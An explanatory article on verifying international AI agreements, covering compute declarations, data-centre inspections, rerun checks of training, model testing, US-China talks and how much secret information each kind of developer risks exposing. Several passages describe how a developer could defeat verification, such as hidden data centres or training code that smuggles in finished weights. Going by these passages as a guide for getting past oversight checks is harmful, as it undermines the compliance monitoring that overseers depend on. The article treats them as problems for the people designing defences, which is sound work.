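# How verification exposure differs across closed, open-weight and state-backed AI developers

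## What AI verification checks, and the four kinds of developer

AI verification is any process by which one party to an AI agreement checks whether another party is keeping it. The party that has to show compliance is the Prover, and the party or body that checks is the Verifier. A Prover might be a company, or a state answering for the companies on its territory. A Verifier might be a rival government, an international inspectorate or a laboratory that both sides trust. No AI treaty with inspections is in force, so knowledge of verification comes from technical designs, domestic laws, what companies and governments disclose about themselves, and the history of arms control.

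Under the New START nuclear treaty, an inspector could stand in front of a missile and count its warheads. An AI model, by contrast, is a file of weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever has the weights can run the model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Producing weights takes training data, a training recipe and computing power. Training data is the text, code, images and other material a model learns from. The training recipe is the architecture, data mixture, settings and methods used to turn that material into a working model. Computing power comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres, and developers measure it in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Many verification designs start with chips because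 they are bulky and expensive and use a lot of electricity, whereas data and recipes are as easy to copy as weights.

### The five checks

Suppose two governments agree that no developer may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model without first notifying the other government and passing an agreed safety test. Five kinds of check could help establish whether developers comply. The evidence for how these checks would work is mostly technical designs, plus a few domestic laws.

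The simplest is to have developers declare large training runs. Domestic law already does this in places. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

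6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That matches the total Meta gave, and it falls above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Anyone can do this calculation for Llama because Meta published the inputs. When a developer publishes nothing, the Verifier needs some other way to test its declaration.

One way to check how much training a developer could have done is to inspect its data centres. Meta trained that model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each managing roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they did about 5.5 × 10^23 operations a day, so the whole run needed about 69 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can use the same arithmetic to calculate the most training it could have done in a given period, without seeing any model. A cautious inspector would use the chip's theoretical peak, which is about two and a half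 times the rate Meta achieved. The resulting limit is too low if the developer has a second, undeclared site. The chip count also doesn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering chatbot queries.

A rerun check addresses that last question. The Verifier repeats a sampled piece of the declared computation on trusted machines to see whether the result matches.

Testing models means giving a finished or nearly finished model tasks and scoring what it can do, for instance whether it can help someone break into a computer network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary arrangements. Testers learn more about what a model is capable of if they can switch off its safeguards than if they have only a chat window. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill or the tester may have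 failed to draw it out. Someone also has to establish that the model tested is the one the developer releases.

Monitoring use after release covers records of misuse, reports of serious incidents and, in stronger versions, logs of what large customers do with a model. It works as long as the model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Once people can download the weights and run them on their own machines, there is no central log to inspect.

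Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the field differently in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. The paper's twelve authors include both Chinese and Western researchers, and the Safe AI Forum, a research and dialogue organisation, published it on 24 November 2026. They examine how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the labels, oversight relies on people and institutions with a right to inspect, proof relies on technical evidence that a sceptic can confirm without trusting the Prover, and infrastructure relies on the chips and buildings themselves. Model testing and the monitoring of use would then belong mainly to oversight, rerun checks to proof, and chip counting to infrastructure, though an inspector who counts chips is also exercising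 oversight.

The hypothetical rule above shows why the approaches would have to be combined. A chip count can reveal that a developer has far more capacity than it declared, but it cannot show that a model passed its safety test. A test result cannot rule out a second, larger model. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, more testing and talks with public authorities and industry. Their paper is good evidence that researchers on both sides can work from a shared vocabulary, but not that either government would let the other's inspectors in.

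### The four kinds of developer

What a check can reveal depends on what the Prover keeps secret, which varies between developers. Grouping developers into four types makes them easier to compare.

A closed frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops leading models, keeps the weights private and sells access. An open-weight releaser, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publishes a model's weights for download, usually without the training data or the full training method. A hyperscaler runs very large data centres and rents computing power to customers, called tenants, whose work may be as secret as anything the hyperscaler owns. Amazon and Microsoft are the largest hyperscalers. A state-backed developer is one that a government owns, funds, directs or relies on for sensitive work. Clear examples are the Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government funds, and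 China Telecom, a state-owned company with its own family of language models.

These examples fit more than one type. The Technology Innovation Institute publishes the weights of its Falcon models. China Telecom has also released weights and runs one of China's big cloud businesses, so it fits three of the four descriptions. The types are better understood as roles, and a large company usually plays several. Based on the companies' own announcements and some press reports, five of the best-known developers fit these roles as follows.

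| Company | Keeps models closed | Publishes weights | Rents out computing power | Works for a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Gemma, a smaller family | Yes, through Google Cloud | US defence contract, July 2025 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Llama | Built its data centres mainly for its own use | Opened Llama to US defence agencies, November 2024 |
| Alibaba | Its largest Qwen models, such as Qwen3-Max | Most other Qwen models | Yes, through Alibaba Cloud | US officials allege help to China's military; Alibaba denies it |
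| OpenAI | Its main GPT models | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Mainly a tenant of Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | US defence contract, June 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No major model | Its main models, including R1 | Sells access to its own models only | A US official alleged help to China's military, June 2025 |

Google fits every category. It keeps its best model closed, releases a smaller one with open weights, and works for the US Department of Defense. It also rents chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's processors. An inspector checking Gemini in a Google data centre may therefore be near machines that hold another lab's weights. Alibaba has a similar mix of businesses in China.

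A company can change roles, as Meta did. For two years it was the leading American advocate of open weights. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced, and the following April the company launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. A treaty that listed Meta as an open-weight developer in 2024 would have been out of date within two years.

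OpenAI has moved a little in the other direction, toward open weights. Its two gpt-oss models were its first large language models with published weights since 2019, though it still keeps its strongest systems private. It also depends heavily on other companies' data centres. In November 2025 it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon, in addition to its older arrangement with Microsoft. Inspecting a data centre that OpenAI uses therefore often means inspecting another company's facility.

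DeepSeek comes closest to having a single role. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer financed it, and it has published its model weights and unusually detailed accounts of its methods. Whether it is also state-backed is disputed, and the public evidence is mostly claims by US officials, who have a stake in the answer.

The last column is the hardest to fill in for every developer. It makes more sense to ask which projects, staff and machines do government work than whether the whole company is state-backed. If a company counts as state-backed whenever a government relies on it for sensitive work, Google and OpenAI qualify through their defence contracts, and the category applies as much to American companies as to Chinese ones. But the contracts the Department of Defense offered them, worth up to 200 million dollars each, are a small part of either company's business, whereas China Telecom answers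 to the state in everything it does.

The same is true of the other roles. A Verifier inspects a particular building or tests a particular model, and only the secrets in that building or model are at risk. Sorting whole companies into types would hide this. It would also give a company with several roles a reason to move work into the role with the lightest duties, which matters for any rule that exempts open models.

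### Where US-China diplomacy stands

All five companies in the table are American or Chinese, so an agreement that left out either country would miss much of what there is to verify. The two governments have begun to talk, but going by their public statements and press reports, they have not yet agreed to any verification.

In May 2026, during Donald Trump's visit to China, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first exchange took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides set up a separate AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue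 the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said it would take place in November.

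The US and China seem to want different things from the arrangement. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account that belongs to China's state broadcaster and often signals official thinking, published a fuller agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Citing someone involved in the Chinese negotiating team, it reported that time had been short in September and that the specifics would wait for November. It called for the two countries to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and to settle which incidents each must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice. A duty to report,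 with consequences for failing to do so, would be a first step towards verification, but it is also close to what Kratsios ruled out. 玉渊谭天 also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could try out cooperation first as a way around a slow federal government.

American expectations for November were narrower but still practical. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In an interview afterwards, Bessent announced a different AI result,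 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of the interview, mentions neither shared testing methods nor a separate session of the dialogue.

It is unclear, then, whether the November round took place. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The article, an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two countries next discuss requirements that developers must meet before releasing a system, which would give a Verifier something to check.

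The military pledge offers much less to check. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved what the software proposed, and the records that might show this are among the most secret that any state holds.

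The pledge has not eased the competition over chips either. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the remaining business for that meeting.

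## What exposure means and how to compare it

If the US and China agree to inspections, developers will have to show outsiders things they now keep private. Exposure is the expected loss from information a check reveals that isn't already public. The loss is weighted by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an exposure of $10 million, even if nothing ends up leaking. The evidence on such losses comes mainly from arms control history and technical designs, with some from press reports on the voluntary reviews that AI companies have begun to allow.

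Burden is exposure plus the money and staff time a developer spends on a check and the delay the check causes. A lab that postpones a release for three weeks while testers work bears a burden even if the testers learn nothing secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states bargaining over arms and treats inspection itself as free, because inspectors' budgets are typically negligible next to the cost of an arms race or a war. That simplification suits superpowers better than companies, because a delay might hurt a lab racing to release its next model more than any likely leak would.

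Assurance is how much a check reduces the Verifier's doubt that the Prover is keeping the rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, each requiring more access than the one below.

| Level of assurance | Typical length | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an ordinary interface, and a little internal information |
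| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, part of the training data |
| 3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model, and any area of concern |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Systems, hardware and management in enough depth to catch deliberate deception |

In this scheme, exposure rises with assurance, but more exposure does not always provide more assurance. An auditor who read every customer's chat logs would learn many secrets but almost nothing about how many chips the company had used for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, but reports that the framework's own designers consider the highest levels of assurance not yet feasible.

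How much assurance is enough is a political question. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that seismologists set neither number. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have added assurance, but they would also have let inspectors spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

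### The transparency-security tradeoff

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff in their Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. A Verifier needs enough information to tell whether the Prover is complying, but a state will limit that information to protect national security secrets. An inspector who visits a military base to check its nuclear weapons may also learn where the base is vulnerable.

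The idea comes from Coe and Vaynman, who argue that monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating without giving the monitoring side too large a military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no deal is possible, even one that would leave both sides better off. They argue that this happened in Iraq after the Gulf War. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. As a result, the inspections never reassured the outside world.

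Harack and colleagues name three factors that affect how severe the tradeoff is. The first is how sensitive the information is. The second is specificity, meaning how closely the information revealed matches the information needed. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system partly because an effective one would have had to gather information about civilian biotechnology, potentially including trade secrets. The third is how much the Verifier can find out without the Prover's help. If spies and satellites have already revealed everything an inspector might happen to see, an inspection reveals nothing new. Coe and Vaynman give the example of the naval limits between the world wars, which governed large warships because states could verify those by espionage alone.

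The Oxford report focuses on states and covers companies only briefly. It predicts that methods good enough to reassure militaries and intelligence agencies would protect commercial secrets in most cases. That is plausible for encryption and secure buildings, but less convincing for people, because an inspector could take a better-paid job with a competing firm, a risk that armies don't face.

### A formula for comparing developers

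To compare developers it helps to split exposure into parts. For each secret that a check might reveal, take three quantities and multiply them, then add up the results:

exposure = sum over secrets of (p × n × L)

Here p is the chance that the check passes the secret to someone able to use it, n is the share of the secret that is not already public, and L is the loss if all of it is revealed. The formula is this reference's own way of keeping track of these quantities, which would be rough guesses for any real developer. They roughly match the three factors in the Oxford report: a more specific check lowers p, more sensitive information raises L, and outside knowledge lowers n.

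Two imaginary developers undergo the same data-centre inspection. Lab A keeps its weights private, while Lab B has published its weights and a paper describing part of its training recipe. The numbers below are invented, and L is the same for both labs so that they differ only in what they have published.

| Secret | p | n | L | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's weights | 2% | 1 | $2 billion | $40 million |
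| Lab A's training recipe | 5% | 0.9 | $1 billion | $45 million |
| Lab B's weights | 2% | 0 | $2 billion | $0 |
| Lab B's training recipe | 5% | 0.6 | $1 billion | $30 million |

Lab A's exposure is $85 million, nearly three times Lab B's $30 million. Publishing the weights eliminated the exposure from theft of the weights, because anyone can download them, but it reduced the exposure from the training recipe much less.

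The gap also depends on the type of check. Suppose the Verifier switches to a check that requires staff to read the training code, and the chance of losing the recipe rises from 5% to 50%. Lab A's exposure becomes $490 million, only about 1.6 times Lab B's $300 million. A claim that open developers have less to fear from verification is therefore incomplete without a description of the check.

The arithmetic is cruder than it looks. Half a recipe may be worth almost nothing to a rival, or it may contain the one trick that mattered. Rivals can also combine pieces of information. Daley notes that a series of summary reports on chip use could reveal the rhythm of a lab's experiments, particularly if a rival compared them with power consumption, hiring and satellite images. Stored data may reveal more later, when better AI systems can analyse it, so p has to cover the whole period for which the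 secret is valuable, not just the day of the visit.

"Public" is also a simplification. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies and that other thefts have probably gone undetected. If a rival government already has a lab's recipe, that government's inspectors can do little further harm by seeing it. The lab would still count the recipe as secret, so it would resist the inspection.

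Another problem is that governments may not judge exposure by expected loss. Daley expects an inspected state to judge the risk of granting access by the worst case. The state could then resist a check that risks a single disaster far more than one that risks many small leaks, even if the expected loss is the same.

### Four kinds of loss

L can stand for different things. The most familiar is competitive loss, where a rival copies a developer's methods or learns its plans. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared this from embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company. Both labs had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Another person told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a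 model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Redacting this shared information reduces assurance as well as exposure.

The companies described their practice more favourably. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details and that reviewers can disclose when it has made large cuts. Readers who know about a large cut can at least put less trust in the report. Anthropic said that reviewers it has worked with before decide what to publish, though it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms.

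Legal loss, by contrast, doesn't require a leak. Suppose inspectors searching training data for weapons research find a folder of pirated books. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a leak as unauthorised access, and these inspectors had permission to look. The developer could still face a lawsuit. However, the writers whose books were pirated may gain what the developer loses, so a large legal exposure explains why a developer would resist inspection but isn't a good reason to exempt it.

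Treaty rules can narrow this risk. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids inspectors to record information they come across incidentally that has no bearing on compliance. An AI treaty with the same rule would keep the pirated books out of the inspectors' notes, unless the agreement covered copyright. Technical methods might help too. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that better ways to verify training data would let weaker disclosure requirements still give meaningful guarantees, including on copyright.

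A developer also holds other people's secrets. Users type medical questions into chatbots, and businesses upload contracts or commission their own versions of a model. If a check reveals this material, the customers suffer first, and the developer then loses money through compensation claims and cancelled contracts. Baker and colleagues say verification has to protect individuals' privacy as well as corporate intellectual property and state secrets. A developer that has promised its customers confidentiality can't simply waive it for an inspector.

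Information that seems commercially unimportant can still harm national security if it is revealed. According to Daley, monitoring computing power might show a rival state how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national-security work. Harack and colleagues note that a military that considers its chips crucial to its strength won't want a Verifier to know where they all are, while an ordinary business might not mind much.

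The company that owns the chips may bear little of that last loss itself. If the Prover is a state answering for its companies, the loss counts toward the state's total exposure. A company acting as the Prover may have little exposure of its own, but its government could still forbid the inspection.

### Who learns the secret

The harm from disclosing a secret depends on who learns it. For example, a lab's home government could use the date and size of the lab's next training run to plan regulation, and is unlikely to compete with the lab. A rival government could use them to judge how far behind it is and whether to speed up. An international inspectorate has no use for them beyond its job, so the danger is that it passes them on. A rival firm could time its own launch to spoil the lab's. The formula therefore has a separate p and L for each possible recipient.

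Past arms control treaties give some guide to who the first recipient would be. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 such treaties. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. A US-China agreement that followed this pattern would send American inspectors to Chinese sites and Chinese inspectors to American ones, which maximises the risk to national security. However, the sample is small, and none of the treaties concerned AI.

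An international inspectorate would avoid handing secrets directly to a rival government, but its staff might leave for better-paid jobs at AI labs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency at $80,000–130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on leading AI models may earn $500,000–3 million. On those figures, an inspector hired by a lab as a senior engineer would earn about 4 to 38 times as much.

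Only some inspectors could make that move. Counting chips takes little knowledge of how to train a model, so a lab has little reason to pay millions for someone who can do it. But a check that involves reading a training recipe needs inspectors who can understand it, and a rival would most want to hire those people. The pay gap therefore raises p most for the secrets where L is already high.

The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years, so all of them eventually leave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this rule already causes a brain drain. The OPCW's main protection after inspectors leave is legal. Staff must never disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, and they sign individual secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The Uppsala team estimates that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so five years would outlast the value of many technical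 secrets. Enforcement looks weaker, because it would be hard to prove that an engineer's good idea came from an inspection three years earlier, and under the treaty the organisation is not liable for its staff's breaches.

The safeguards that AI labs are negotiating have the same gap. Reuters reports that they include having lab employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at the same time. Neither would stop an evaluator from moving to a competitor the following year.

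### Two hard cases

The definition of exposure should make sense in extreme cases. A developer that publishes its weights, data, code and chip records, and holds no customer data, has zero exposure because every n is zero. It may still be unable to show that it complies with a limit on training, because nothing it publishes can prove that it has no second data centre.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates how large such a hidden site could be, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips. Without active concealment, facilities remain mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 chips. With concealment, the paper cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At the rate Meta achieved in training Llama 3.1, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and 10,000 would take about 289 days. A hidden site in that range could therefore break the hypothetical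 rule from the previous section within a year, or within a month if it had 100,000 chips.

Rules on research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI research needs relatively few chips and that its other inputs leave no notable physical trace. Harack and colleagues describe the general difficulty as an asymmetric burden of proof, since it is much easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. They suggest that inspectors account for as many of a country's chips as they can, because chips are finite and fewer would then remain for a secret project. This works only if inspectors know how many chips there were to begin with.

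So the open developer has no exposure, but the Verifier gets little assurance. The search for hidden machines would also spread to places the developer doesn't own, perhaps including military bases. The developer's government could then face a large exposure.

The opposite case is a Prover with many secrets that can show compliance without revealing them, as the Soviet Union could under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes as externally identical. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from outside. The missiles' designs were extremely sensitive and almost nothing about them was public, but the check had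 little chance of revealing them, so p was low and exposure was therefore low.

Engineers have since tried to narrow such measurements further. A full spectrum from a warhead contains so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive. The device in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) counts neutrons only within a few preset time windows and never records a spectrum. This is meant to give the inspector the minimum needed to judge whether the warhead is genuine.

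AI has early equivalents. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data that neither side revealed to the other. The demonstration relied on technology related to confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data during processing. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on it to stop a determined attack by a country like the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, which would take years of work. A state that used one might have very little exposure but still bear a heavy burden.

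These methods also need a precise question. A neutron detector could show which missile was in the canister, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no comparable method can yet detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they occur. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could one day evaluate another model and report only the result. Both sides would first have to be satisfied that the inspecting system would not leak information.

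## Closed frontier labs: private weights, training methods and unreleased models

Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in late November, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Both are closed frontier labs, and a rival that obtained their weights could offer the same service without paying for the training. Such labs therefore seem to have more to lose from inspection than any other kind of developer. The evidence on whether they do comes from a technical design for rerun checks, figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published about themselves in late 2026, and lawsuits and accusations about leaks.

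### What a closed lab keeps private

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Checks that touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without training it | Rerun checks |
| Architecture and size | Copy the design and estimate what the service costs to run | Rerun checks |
| Training recipe | Train a similar model more cheaply | Rerun checks |
| Data sources | Gather or license the same material | Rerun checks |
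| Unreleased models | See how far ahead the lab is | Declarations, model testing, rerun checks |
| Plans | Time a launch or an order for chips | Declarations, data-centre inspections |

The table omits monitoring of use after release because such monitoring mostly exposes customers' secrets. Model testers can query a model running on the lab's own machines, so they can learn what an unreleased model can do without getting a copy of its weights.

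A closed lab that declares only the total compute used to train a model reveals little about the model's size. A model with 200 billion weights, trained on about 32 trillion tokens, would have needed the same total as Llama 3.1 405B, which has twice as many weights.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database of all the chip time it uses. Their sample entries include the user, a training script, a named data mixture and a model labelled as a preview. The public would see only the shares, for example that 66% of a company's computing power goes to making its models more capable. But to confirm that figure, a Verifier would have to see the underlying entries, which would show a rival much of the lab's research programme. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but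 they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

### How a rerun check works

A rerun check needs the most private material because nobody can repeat a computation without everything that went into it. Baker and colleagues describe this kind of check in their working paper for RAND, an American research institute.

The lab begins by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken at regular intervals during training, along with the code, data and settings that led from each checkpoint to the next. Baker and colleagues would have developers declare the weights, the training code, the training and usage data, and any intermediate results the check requires. Developers would declare this material by putting it into a protected system, and the Verifier's staff would not receive their own copy.

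The lab then has to commit to its records before it knows which part the Verifier will test. It usually does this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. In a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, which Baker and colleagues cite, the chips log fingerprints of the weights during training. The lab can hand these over without revealing anything useful, and it can't later swap in a different checkpoint.

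Next, the Verifier picks segments of the training run at random. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the Verifier picks 10. If the lab lied about a share *s* of the segments, and a false segment always fails the test, then

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *s*)^10

Checking 10 randomly chosen segments out of 1,000 gives about an 89% chance of catching a lab that lied about 20% of the run, but only about a 10% chance if it lied about 1%. The check repeats 1% of the computation, which for Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,000 H100 chips about 11 days at the speed Meta achieved. Sampling can therefore catch large lies with relatively little computation but is poor at catching small ones, which is one reason Baker and colleagues limit their design to work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

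The rerun happens on a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides have secured. The cluster loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. The two won't match perfectly, because training depends slightly on the type of chip and on random variation in the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

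Only the result leaves the building. It could be a single yes or no, or a small agreed amount of detail about what failed.

A lab can't send fingerprints in place of its private material. A fingerprint can confirm that a checkpoint is the right one, but the cluster still has to load the weights to train from them. To repeat a segment of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, the cluster would probably also need the practice tasks and the programs that score them, which labs guard too.

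Even a perfect rerun leaves a gap. It shows that the declared training happened, but the same chips could have trained something else as well. Baker and colleagues would close this gap by comparing the chip time that the declared work needed with the chip time that sensors recorded:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that is achieved in practice. Meta's chips reached about 40%, so the formula accounts for about 27 million chip-hours. If power meters showed that 16,000 chips had been busy for 100 days, or 38 million chip-hours, Meta would have to explain about 11 million. The check is weak because the Verifier could misjudge utilisation. If it assumed 50%, it would account for only 21 million chip-hours and wrongly suspect Meta of hiding 5 million. According to Baker and colleagues,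 utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software quality.

### What protects the secrets during a rerun

In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the Verifier supplies and operates the machines, so the lab can't rig the result. The lab, or someone it trusts, controls the space around the machines and can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, supervise the operators, restrict what their screens display and search them for storage devices as they leave. Somebody could still take a bribe, but Baker and colleagues point out that the lab already accepts this risk in its own data centres.

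The main protection is a limit on how much information leaves the lab. If each check could send out one kilobyte, extracting the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1's weights would take 810 million checks. But one kilobyte is enough to describe a clever training trick, so the limit protects weights far better than methods. To protect its methods, the lab also has to examine the contents of each outgoing message. Baker and colleagues note that a lab that knows which tests the Verifier will run can predict some of the output, which leaves less room for a hidden message.

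A human inspector who reads the code and invents new tests might catch a cheat that a fixed program would miss, but would also remember the code afterward. Fixed programs avoid that problem, but whoever writes one has to anticipate every way of cheating.

The alternative to a trusted cluster is confidential computing on the lab's own chips, so the weights never have to move. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Chipmakers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

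### How ready the method is

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical verification methods until research makes substantial progress, and they wrote that most of the open problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, an amount Anthropic takes in about every half hour at the rate Parekh gives. They expected another $2–10 million for related hardware.

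Costs vary widely between parts of the system. Storing the records adds little cost, according to Baker and colleagues, but measuring chip use precisely might take one sensor for every AI chip, or millions in total. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. If the Verifier doesn't trust the lab's type of chip, the lab may have to convert its code for different hardware, because imitating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real one.

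The most worrying weakness is that a lab could write code that only pretends to train. For example, it could hide finished weights in the training data and have the program copy them out at the right moment. The rerun would then reproduce the declared result perfectly, although the declared training never produced it. One defence is to require that all training code has the same mathematical structure:

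W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i), where g_i = ∇_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))

W_i is the weights at step i, and X_i is the data used in that step. The model f makes predictions, L measures how wrong they are, and the gradient g_i shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. The update rule u uses the gradients so far to compute the change in the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting u to fewer than 10,000 characters, too few to hide a finished model. The Verifier can then concentrate on f, which could still contain a hidden trick.

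Under the rule, an honest lab may have to maintain two versions of its code, one in the required form for inspection and another that runs at full speed. A lab that invents a training method that doesn't fit the required form would have to persuade the Verifier to accept it, and asking would reveal the invention.

### Do closed labs have the most to lose?

Closed labs arguably have more to lose from verification than open-weight developers, which have already published their weights. A closed lab has published almost nothing that would help a rival copy its best model, and it also has models that nobody outside the lab has used. In the formula from the previous section, *n*, the share of a secret that isn't already public, is close to 1 for nearly everything in the table above.

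Secrets can get out through hiring as well as inspection. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one lab and start at another within days. In mid-2025 Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers for its new superintelligence lab and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist. Even without taking any files, the recruits could save Meta time and money by knowing which experiments had failed.

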